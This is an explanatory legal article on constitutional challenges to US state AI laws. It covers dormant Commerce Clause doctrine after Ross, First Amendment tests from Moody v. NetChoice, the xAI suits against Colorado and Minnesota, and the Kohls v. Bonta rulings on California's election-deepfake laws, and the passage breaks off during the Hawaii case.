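# Dormant Commerce Clause and First Amendment challenges to state AI laws

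## How can a state AI law be challenged if no federal law overrides it?

Dormant Commerce Clause and First Amendment challenges to state AI laws are lawsuits that ask federal courts to strike down those laws as violations of the US Constitution. The dormant Commerce Clause is a limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce, and it applies even where Congress has passed no law. The First Amendment protects speech from government interference, including by states. Companies and individual speakers have brought such suits against laws on subjects including election deepfakes (*Kohls v. Bonta*) and the data used to train AI models (*xAI v. Bonta*). The US Justice Department has also challenged a state AI law in court.

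Conflicts between federal and state law more often involve preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can state the override in a statute, or a court can find it implied, for instance when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law would frustrate Congress's purpose. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law too, but only with power that Congress has given them. The challenger must always identify a federal law, and for AI there are few candidates. Some older statutes apply to parts of the subject, such as Section 230, which shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, but no federal statute sets general rules for building or selling AI systems.

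Congress came close to overriding state AI laws in 2025, when the Republican budget bill included a moratorium that would have required states and localities to stop enforcing most AI-specific laws, for ten years in the first version and five in a later one. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, the law student Thomas Farlow notes the irony that senators declined to use their power under the Commerce Clause against state AI laws, but courts may now strike down those laws under the same clause. The Senate vote doesn't protect the laws from such challenges, because a provision deleted from a bill has no legal effect.

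Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A bipartisan House draft followed in June 2026 (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*), and a Senate draft in September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these has become law. According to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, November 29, 2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute." The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.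 One of its two sponsors now wants it to preserve any state law that is more protective.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws at odds with the administration's policy, and the Justice Department set it up in January 2026. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order directed two White House advisers to prepare a preemption bill for Congress. In the meantime, the task force was to sue on the grounds that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. The order also required the Commerce Department to list state laws that may force AI companies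 to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, made another attempt to override state AI laws without Congress. It sought comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had rewritten the act in May, before any court ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought over it. A policy analyst said in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that state lawmakers, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

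### Two routes through the Constitution

A hypothetical law shows how the two constitutional arguments differ. Suppose a state requires every company whose chatbot is available to state residents to display a state-written warning above any answer about vaccines. The requirement applies to all of the chatbot's users, including those in other states. An out-of-state company sues.

The Commerce Clause claim depends on where the law applies and how much it burdens interstate trade. The company would argue extraterritoriality, the objection that a state law controls conduct taking place wholly outside the state, such as a conversation between a firm in Oregon and a user in Ohio. It would also ask for Pike balancing, under which a court strikes down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, and would present figures for what a nationwide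 redesign costs. Both arguments have been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* in 2023. The company could not argue that the law favors local firms, since it treats everyone alike, and Farlow finds the significant state AI laws similarly even-handed. The Commerce Clause claim doesn't depend on the product consisting of words, so a lawnmower maker facing a nationwide design rule could make the same case.

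The First Amendment claim depends on what expression the law restricts or compels, and hardly at all on geography. This law compels the company to give a warning it would rather not give. Limiting the rule to users inside the state would remove most of the commerce claim but leave the speech claim unchanged. If the legislature instead replaced the warning with a nationwide rule about what kind of server companies use to run their chatbots, only the commerce claim would remain. Congress may authorize states to burden interstate commerce, because it holds the power over that commerce, but it cannot authorize them to violate the First Amendment.

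### How the choice of test decides speech cases

A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. The vaccine warning requirement is content-based because it depends on what an answer is about. A viewpoint-based law singles out one side of an argument, such as a law requiring the warning only above answers critical of vaccines. Courts are especially suspicious of viewpoint-based laws. The warning, like many mandatory disclosures, is also compelled speech, meaning speech that the government requires someone to make.

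Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling state interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. The chatbot warning fails this test if a public information campaign would protect people as well. A law that regulates speech without regard to content, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial or important interest and a reasonably close fit between law and aim, but not the least restrictive means. Some compelled disclosures face a still more lenient test. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertising, a state may make businesses disclose plain facts in their advertisements if the requirement reasonably relates to preventing deception and does not unduly burden speech.

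Lawyers fight hard over which test applies because the choice can decide whether a provision survives, as a 2025 ruling on a California law about children and social media shows. The challenger was NetChoice, a trade association with 41 members, including Google and Meta, according to The Star's *California limits on 'addictive' social media feeds for children largely upheld* (2025). The trial court classed a provision restricting the visibility of like counts as content-neutral and found that it passed intermediate scrutiny, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed, holding that the provision was not the least restrictive way to protect minors' mental health. It also held that another provision, which makes minors' accounts private by default, was content-neutral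 and survived intermediate scrutiny.

### Standing and preliminary injunctions

A plaintiff must first have standing, which requires an actual or threatened injury, traceable to the conduct it complains of, that a favorable ruling would remedy. A company that must rebuild its chatbot can usually show such an injury, but merely disagreeing with the law is not enough. A trade association may sue on its members' behalf unless the court would need those members to take part individually. This rule was an obstacle for NetChoice when it challenged California's limits on personalized feeds, because whether a feed is expressive depends on each member's own algorithm, according to Crowell & Moring. A claim can also fail because it comes too early. The Ninth Circuit declined to decide NetChoice's as-applied objection to an age-verification rule because the rule would not start until 2027. Rulings based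 on standing or timing leave open whether the provision is constitutional.

Many decisions in this field concern a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement while the case continues, without finally deciding it. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show four things:

- it is likely to win in the end;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
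- the balance of hardships tips its way;
- the order would serve the public interest.

In speech cases, whether a court grants a preliminary injunction depends mostly on the first factor, likelihood of success, because courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable harm. Courts don't presume that compliance costs are irreparable, although they may be if the company could never recover the money from the state. A judge who grants the injunction has found the law probably invalid, but a judge may deny one simply because the plaintiff's evidence was weak.

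### *Moody v. NetChoice* and the price of a facial challenge

A plaintiff must also decide how much of the law to attack. A facial challenge is a claim that a law is invalid in general, while an as-applied challenge contests only its use against particular conduct. A company that wins an as-applied challenge protects itself, but the state can still enforce the law against others. A successful facial challenge can invalidate the whole statute, which is what an industry association usually wants. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court emphasized that facial challenges are hard to win.

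The case began with two laws from 2021. Florida's law covered platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. Among other things, it barred them from demoting posts by or about political candidates. Texas barred platforms with over 50 million monthly users from removing, demoting or otherwise "censoring" posts because of their viewpoint. Both states also required platforms to explain removals to the affected user. NetChoice and a second trade association brought facial challenges, and trial judges in both states issued preliminary injunctions. The Eleventh Circuit largely upheld the injunction against Florida. The Fifth Circuit reversed the one against Texas, reasoning that content moderation is not speech.

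All nine justices agreed to throw out both appellate rulings, for a reason separate from the dispute about speech. The parties had argued as if the laws applied only to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, but in a facial challenge a court must first work out everything the law covers. The justices wondered whether these laws also covered direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy, payments on Venmo, and Uber. A court must then decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and it can strike down the whole law only if those substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. No one had done this analysis, so the justices sent the cases back.

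Outside the First Amendment, facial challenges usually face a stricter test. The challenger must show that no set of circumstances exists in which the law would be valid, or that the law lacks any "plainly legitimate sweep". The hypothetical chatbot company would have to meet this test if it brought a facial challenge under the Commerce Clause.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, then corrected the Fifth Circuit's First Amendment analysis. Older cases had protected a newspaper from having to print candidates' replies, and parade organizers from having to admit a group whose message they did not want. In those cases, selecting and arranging other people's speech was itself expression, even though the parade organizers let in nearly everyone else. By contrast, a shopping mall that had to admit leafleters and law schools that had to host military recruiters lost their cases because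 they were not expressing anything in the activity at issue. The majority likened Facebook and YouTube to the newspaper because each enforces written standards about which messages it disfavors. Facebook had removed more than 25 million pieces of "hate speech content" in one quarter of 2021.

The majority also rejected Texas's justification for the law, which was to create a better balance of views on the platforms. It held that a government may not alter private speakers' choices for that purpose. The justices did not need to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, because an interest in rebalancing speech fails even intermediate scrutiny, the less demanding test.

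The weight of this part of the opinion is debatable. Five justices joined all of it, though they called the record incomplete. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that it was unnecessary to the result and urged the Court to reconsider *Zauderer*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought it was too early to say how the principles applied to particular feeds. Still, the majority wrote this part as an instruction to the lower courts, which have reason to follow it.

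In a footnote, the majority declined to address feeds that respond solely to how users behave online, with no independent standards about content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the opinion, reasoned that the First Amendment protects people's decision to remove posts on some topic, even if they write an algorithm that does most of the deleting. An algorithm that serves each user more of what that user seems to like might be different, she wrote. She also left open whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a large language model determines what counts as hateful. She advised platforms to bring as-applied challenges, in which a court can look at one function at a time.

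A year later, the Ninth Circuit rejected NetChoice's facial challenge to California's limits on personalized feeds because NetChoice had not built the factual record to show which feeds are expressive. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* notes that the judges read *Moody* as leaving the outer limits of that question open; EPIC had filed briefs urging that outcome. A company challenging an AI law faces a further difficulty because *Moody* concerned platforms that arrange what other people have written. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the text or images a model generates are speech and, if so, whose speech they are.

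## Does the Commerce Clause limit state laws that reach AI companies elsewhere?

The dormant Commerce Clause still limits how far a state can regulate AI companies elsewhere, but since 2023 the limit has been narrow. A challenger can make three arguments: discrimination against out-of-state business, extraterritoriality and Pike balancing. The Supreme Court addressed all three in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California pork law whose costs fell mostly on farmers in other states.

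### Discrimination against out-of-state business

A state law that favors local firms over out-of-state competitors is almost always invalid. The state can save it only by showing that it is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose. In 2019, for example, the Supreme Court struck down Tennessee's residency requirement for liquor store licenses. In *Ross*, the Court called the rule against discrimination the "very core" of the doctrine.

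Dormant Commerce Clause arguments rarely help against state AI laws, because most of these laws treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike. A challenger must show more than that the burden falls on out-of-state companies. In *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit described an earlier Supreme Court case about a Maryland law that barred oil producers and refiners from running gas stations. All of Maryland's gasoline came from other states, so only interstate companies had to give up stations, but the Court found no discrimination. By the same reasoning, a state with no AI developers of its own could regulate developers in California. An AI law would be more vulnerable if it required companies to hire auditors based in the state.

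### How *Ross* narrowed extraterritoriality

California voters approved the pork law, Proposition 12, in 2018. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stand up, stretch or turn around, or from the offspring of those pigs. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains that the ban applies even if the farm is in another state. Two trade groups sued. They conceded that the law imposed the same burdens on farmers inside and outside California. They mainly argued that the Constitution contains an "almost per se" rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere.

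The groups drew this rule from older cases about prices. The law professor Brannon Denning (2023) traces the history of those cases in his paper *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), the Court struck down a New York ban on selling milk bought out of state for less than New York's minimum price. *Brown-Forman* (1986) and *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) concerned laws that tied the price of alcohol in one state to its price in others. In *Healy*, the Court said the "critical inquiry" was whether a law's practical effect is to control conduct beyond the state's borders. Taken literally, that test would invalidate a great many ordinary state laws.

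All nine justices rejected the "almost per se" rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, interpreted the older cases as being about protectionism. New York had shielded its dairy farmers from cheaper out-of-state milk, and the alcohol laws had required out-of-state sellers to give up their cost advantages. He wrote that in a connected national market "many (maybe most)" state laws influence behavior elsewhere, so the proposed rule would threaten inspection, quarantine and health laws that states have long had the power to pass.

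The majority did not approve every law that reaches across a border. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), a plurality objected to an Illinois corporate takeover law because it directly regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois. A footnote in *Ross* leaves open the possibility that such a law is unconstitutional when the people it regulates have no connection to the state. Denning concludes that the Commerce Clause no longer includes an extraterritoriality doctrine, and that any limits must come from other parts of the Constitution, such as the Due Process Clause. That goes somewhat too far, because the footnote doesn't rule out the Commerce Clause and an appeals court has since relied on the footnote.

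### Why the pork producers lost although balancing survived

The producers also asked for Pike balancing. They put the immediate cost of compliance at $290 million to $348 million, or about $13 per pig. The trial court had dismissed their case before hearing any evidence, so the Supreme Court had to decide only whether the complaint described a valid claim. The justices disagreed about whether it plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, which a challenger must show before a court applies the balancing test. They also disagreed about whether judges can weigh economic costs against a moral benefit such as less cruelty to animals.

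| Justices | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Can a court do the weighing? | Result they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Producers lose |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Producers lose |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Producers lose |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Lower court reconsiders |

Five justices thought the burden on interstate commerce was substantial, and six thought courts could weigh such a burden against a law's benefits, but only four held both views. The producers needed five justices who held both, so they lost five to four.

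Gorsuch saw no substantial burden because farmers could convert their barns, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and competitors could fill any gap. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the complaint described harm to the market itself. A pig's cuts end up in many states, so the producers said that even farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to comply.

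Commentators disagree about when courts can still apply the *Pike* balancing test. The Congressional Research Service concluded that future challengers will have to allege discrimination before a court will apply it. Denning counts six justices who would apply the test to nondiscriminatory laws, plus Barrett when burdens and benefits can be measured on the same scale. Denning's reading fits the votes better. Still, the test rarely helps challengers. A federal appeals court observed in 2023 that the Supreme Court had not struck down a law under *Pike* in more than 30 years.

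The same votes would make it hard for an AI developer to win. If a law's benefit is safety or fairness, three justices would probably refuse to weigh it against financial costs, and the developer would need five of the other six. The developer might do better against a law meant to prevent financial losses, such as those from fraud, because Barrett might then agree to weigh the law's benefits against its costs.

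### Appeals courts since *Ross*

Appeals courts disagree on how much of the extraterritoriality argument is left. The Eighth Circuit took the broader view in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025). Minnesota had barred manufacturers from steeply raising prices on generic drugs that reached its consumers. Manufacturers usually sell to national wholesalers, and none of those in the suit was a Minnesota company. The state conceded that it could penalize a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs ended up in Minnesota. The judges compared this to *Edgar* and held that a challenger need not show discrimination when a law controls the price of wholly out-of-state sales.

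That ruling affirmed a preliminary injunction, so the judges decided only that the drug makers were likely to win. The court declined to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025). In November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota entered a final judgment in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), based on an agreement between the parties.

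The Ninth Circuit was much less receptive to this kind of challenge in *Flynt*. California refuses a license to run a cardroom, where customers play cards against each other, to anyone who owns more than 1% of a casino-style gambling business, even one that is legal where it operates. Cardroom owners argued that California was controlling their investments in other states. The court said *Ross* settled the matter because the older price cases depended on discriminatory purpose, and California was regulating its own cardrooms. It affirmed a final judgment for the state.

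The two rulings are compatible because one concerned sales outside the state and the other a license to do business inside it, but they differ on whether the older price cases can still defeat an even-handed law. Challengers in the Ninth Circuit have one helpful precedent, *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), in which the court struck down a California rule that required a royalty on art sold in other states if the seller lived in California. The *Flynt* judges declined to decide whether that precedent survived *Ross*. The First Circuit refused to let Rhode Island apply its car dealer law across the state border, according to Barack Ferrazzano's *First Circuit Rejects Rhode Island's Cross-Border Dealer Reach*.

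### The early internet and *Pataki*

Courts were once more receptive to the idea that a state cannot regulate online services without regulating the whole country. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial court blocked a New York law against sending sexual material to minors online. The court reasoned that a website could not tell visitors in New York from visitors elsewhere, so it would have to apply New York's rules to everyone. Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes, whom Denning quotes, warned in 2001 that this reasoning threatened nearly every state regulation of internet communications.

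Websites can now usually estimate where a visitor is. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on how reliably services can locate visitors, and that *Ross* supports this approach. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* applies the point to AI. It relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law for pornography sites and noted how much the internet had changed. *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, so its bearing on the Commerce Clause is the essay's inference.

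### One law in three versions

Suppose a state wants companies to test AI hiring tools for bias. A sale rule would bar companies from selling untested tools to employers in the state. A resident rule would make a vendor liable whenever an untested tool screens a resident, wherever the vendor and the employer are. A training rule would require developers to follow a state procedure while they build the model. None of these rules discriminates if it treats local and outside firms alike.

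The sale rule is the safest because it has the same structure as Proposition 12. A vendor in Texas may have to change its product, but only if it wants customers in the regulating state. A Pike claim would also be weak if the vendor could offer a tested version in that state and another version elsewhere.

The resident rule is more vulnerable to challenge. Suppose a Texas vendor licenses its tool to an Ohio employer, which uses it to reject an applicant who lives in the regulating state. If neither company does business in that state, they could invoke the *Edgar* footnote and *Sam Francis*, where one party's residence was not a sufficient connection. The state would answer that the harm fell on its own resident. *Ellison* helps the companies, but its holding concerns prices, which a bias test does not set. They would be wise to bring an as-applied challenge, because the rule also covers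 local vendors and employers, whom the state can plainly regulate. Under *Pike* balancing, they would need to show that identifying residents, or testing every tool, substantially burdens the national market.

If the training rule covers only developers that sell in the state, *Ross* is a serious obstacle to an extraterritoriality claim, because Proposition 12 also regulates how out-of-state producers make what they sell. If the rule covers a developer that offers nothing in the state, the *Edgar* footnote applies. The *Pike* argument is stronger against the training rule than against the sale rule. A farmer can raise some pigs separately for California, but a developer that trains one model for the whole country may have to follow the rule everywhere, train a second model or withdraw from the state. This resembles the market-wide effect that troubled Roberts.

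California's SB 53 also concerns how companies develop AI, but it mainly requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It does not prescribe a training method. Developers can publish one document for the whole country, so they would struggle to show the kind of burden that a rule on training methods might impose.

### How much evidence of burden does a court need?

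The industry's argument starts from the limits on state laws that *Ross* left in place. The American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo written for the industry group by the law firm Arnold & Porter, cites *Ellison* as proof that states still may not regulate the price of out-of-state sales, even if they don't tie it to in-state prices. But *Ellison* concerned drug prices, and applying it to AI design would be a large extension that the decision itself does not make.

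Companies also object to the cost of following different rules in each state, a concern that also appears in the president's executive order on state AI laws. The objection has some legal support. The *Healy* opinion warned of inconsistent legislation, and the Ninth Circuit accepts that states can create a substantial burden through inconsistent regulation of activities that are "inherently national." The Congressional Research Service notes that *Ross* did not settle how courts should treat conflicting requirements. But different rules don't always conflict. If one state requires an annual bias test and another requires one every six months, a company can satisfy both by testing every six months. It would have a better claim if one state required it to adjust a hiring tool's scores to equalize results between groups and another prohibited the adjustment.

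The Harvard Law Review essay replies that regulatory variety is a normal result of federalism and that challengers need concrete evidence that compliance is infeasible or excessively burdensome, not general claims about innovation or national competitiveness. It adds that AI companies already adjust their products to different jurisdictions. That point is persuasive for features that a company can switch on or off by location, such as a warning or an age check, but less so for rules that affect training, since a company can't use geolocation to change how it has already trained a model.

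Even detailed cost figures may not be enough. In *Flynt*, the Ninth Circuit noted that the *Ross* challenge failed despite costs that Justice Brett Kavanaugh put at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The court also repeated that *Pike* protects the interstate market rather than particular companies. An AI developer in that circuit would therefore need evidence of harm to the market as a whole, perhaps by showing that a rule would drive many developers out of the state or determine the design of models sold everywhere. Roberts would have let the pork producers proceed on plausible allegations of such effects, but he was dissenting in part.

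### *xAI v. Weiser* and the Justice Department's record

xAI brought an extraterritoriality claim against Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, which aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions. It sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, before the act's June 30 effective date. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists due process, equal protection and free speech claims alongside the Commerce Clause claim. According to xAI, the act would force developers to reengineer their models' outputs, a change that a company may find hard to confine to one state. But the act applied to developers that did business in Colorado, so xAI could not easily claim the protection that the *Edgar* footnote may give to companies with no connection to a state.

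Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. This was its first court action against a state AI law under the executive order. The department argued that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause but did not make a Commerce Clause claim.

In *X.AI LLC v. Weiser* (D. Colo. 2026), the parties jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might amend or replace the Colorado AI Act. A magistrate judge granted the request on April 27. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, the order barred investigations and penalties for alleged violations until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise by the state not to enforce the act against xAI, but Squire Patton Boggs called the whole act "effectively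 frozen."

The judge gave practical reasons for the order, quoted in MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026): a pause would spare the parties the cost of litigation, and xAI did not oppose it. The order was not a preliminary injunction and did not assess xAI's chances of winning. HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI would have 28 days to seek an injunction or amend its complaint once Colorado adopted new rules or legislation. By July, after the May rewrite, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described the original act as already repealed. Courts usually treat a challenge to a repealed law as moot, unless the plaintiff has a live claim against its replacement.

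The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force does not appear to have brought a Commerce Clause claim, although the executive order told it to sue on that ground. In August 2026 the department gave its views, without bringing a claim, by filing a statement of interest in xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images. The department took no side on the injunction xAI wanted, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The department argued that the state law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry.

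xAI did not bring a Commerce Clause claim in Minnesota either, even though *Ellison* is a precedent there. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, lists only First Amendment theories. An appeals court temporarily blocked the ban in October, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

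## May a state ban AI-generated election deepfakes and fake nude images?

Federal trial judges have struck down California's and Hawaii's broad bans on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of candidates and officials. The bans covered too much protected political speech, but a narrower election law might survive. No court has issued a final ruling on whether a state may ban AI tools that make fake nude images.

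### A parody of Kamala Harris and two California laws

The leading case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, began with a mock campaign ad. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political humor as "Mr. Reagan," released a video with "PARODY" in its title. In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." Elon Musk shared the video on X the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views, according to the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal. He signed two bills on the subject on September 17, and Kohls sued that day.

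The first law, AB 2839, prohibited anyone from knowingly and with malice distributing election messages with "materially deceptive" content, meaning digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The content also had to be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome. The ban began 120 days before an election and, except for depictions of candidates, continued for 60 days afterward. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages. The law allowed satire only if it carried a label.

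AB 2655 required online platforms with at least a million California users to give residents a way to report deceptive election content, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label whatever met the law's definitions within 72 hours. A candidate or official who disagreed with the platform's answer could seek a court order, as could the attorney general and local prosecutors. X Corp. (2026), which runs X, points out in its appeal brief that the law let no one sue a platform for removing too much.

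The satirical news site The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, joined Kohls in challenging both laws. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble challenged AB 2655.

### Why AB 2839 failed strict scrutiny

In *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for the plaintiffs challenging AB 2839. Both sides agreed that the law had to pass at least strict scrutiny because it restricted political speech on particular topics. Mendez also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, since it penalized fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one.

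California met the first part of the test because Mendez accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He cited robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary and told people not to vote. He also cited expert evidence that deepfakes can change voters' choices or keep them from voting.

The state then compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez found that it went well beyond both. AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm, and it counted harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects" as well as to reputation. Unlike a fraud claim, it did not require a victim who relied on the lie and suffered an actual injury as a result. Mendez was most troubled that almost any viewer could sue a satirist under the law, whereas a defamation suit belongs to the person whose reputation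 suffered.

California also argued that parody was safe because reasonable people don't take it for an authentic record, but the state had weakened this argument by telling the court in 2024 that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real. At a hearing in August 2025, its lawyer would not say whether AB 2839 covered the video. Labeling parody was no solution either. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke," and the label had to stay on screen throughout a video, in text at least as large as any other text. In Kohls's case, it would have filled the frame.

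Mendez listed several less restrictive options for California, which could rely on existing defamation, privacy and copyright law, pay for public education about AI, or pass a narrower statute. The state's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert responded by citing Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checks, and xAI's chatbot Grok. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, welcomes this part of the ruling and argues that private fact-checking should be the first defense against deepfakes. But the evidence Mendez quoted showed only that platforms were adopting these tools. It did not show that corrections reach voters before they vote. California lost on this point because it had the burden of proving that the alternatives would fail.

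Relying on *Moody*, the state argued last that Mendez should uphold the law if its constitutional applications outweighed its unconstitutional ones. He replied that a law that discriminates on its face does so every time the state applies it, so valid applications could not save it. Under that reasoning, the plaintiffs did not need the factual record that NetChoice had failed to build in its own cases. The reasoning is strongest for viewpoint discrimination, the subject of the main precedent he cited. Mendez extended it to distinctions based on content and speaker, where it is easier to dispute because a content-based law can sometimes pass strict scrutiny.

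### What changed between October 2024 and August 2025

Mendez had already issued a preliminary injunction against AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, after finding that Kohls would probably win. He spared one provision, a spoken disclaimer requirement for audio-only content, which he considered reasonable. In his judgment of August 29, 2025, which is final in that court, he rejected that provision too, because it applied only to candidates who made fakes of themselves.

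He also found the law unconstitutionally vague. He reasoned that nobody can reliably predict whether a fake clip will harm a candidate, since one that shows the candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others.

However, the final injunction, issued in 2025, protects only the named plaintiffs, while the 2024 injunction stopped the state from enforcing nearly all of AB 2839 against anyone. Mendez did not explain the change, but two months earlier, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court had restricted injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit. Another satirist could cite Mendez's reasoning but would need a separate order for the same protection.

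### AB 2655 fell under Section 230

The platforms defeated AB 2655 on preemption rather than free speech grounds. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Judge Mendez held that Section 230 preempts the law and did not reach the platforms' other claims.

Section 230 bars states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Mendez had said in court on August 5 that taking down a post is a publisher's decision and that adding a label is much like editing. The duty to handle reports depended on the duties to remove and label posts, so it failed with them. A state senate committee had predicted a Section 230 challenge before the bill passed.

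The injunction protects X Corp. and Rumble. California also agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any other service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube (*Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). That agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

In January 2026, California asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The state argues that the law does not treat platforms as publishers, because it leaves them no editorial choice about covered deepfakes and only requires them to obey the law. X Corp. replies that every statute requires people to obey it, and that a platform would still have to judge under a deadline whether a clip was fake and likely to cause harm. X Corp. has the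 better argument, because if a general duty to follow the law were enough, a state could avoid Section 230 by writing its demands into a statute.

Both sides were still filing briefs in March 2026, when X Corp.'s law firm, Cahill (2026), reported that eleven outside briefs supported the challengers. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled. The Babylon Bee, Kohls and Rumble have also asked it to strike down AB 2655 under the First Amendment, so the appeal could still produce a free speech ruling.

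### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Hawaii's Act 191 allowed criminal penalties as well as lawsuits. From February of each election year until the general election, it barred people from recklessly distributing deceptive digital media that risked harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters." A first offense was usually a petty misdemeanor, but a violation meant to cause violence was a felony. As in California, a large disclaimer made the content legal.

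The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien challenged the act. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green, including one with a sign reading "Satire and parody require labels." Hawaii argued that no reasonable viewer would believe satire. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii answered in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that people had mistaken Babylon Bee articles for real news. O'Brien had standing because she had kept quiet rather than risk prosecution.

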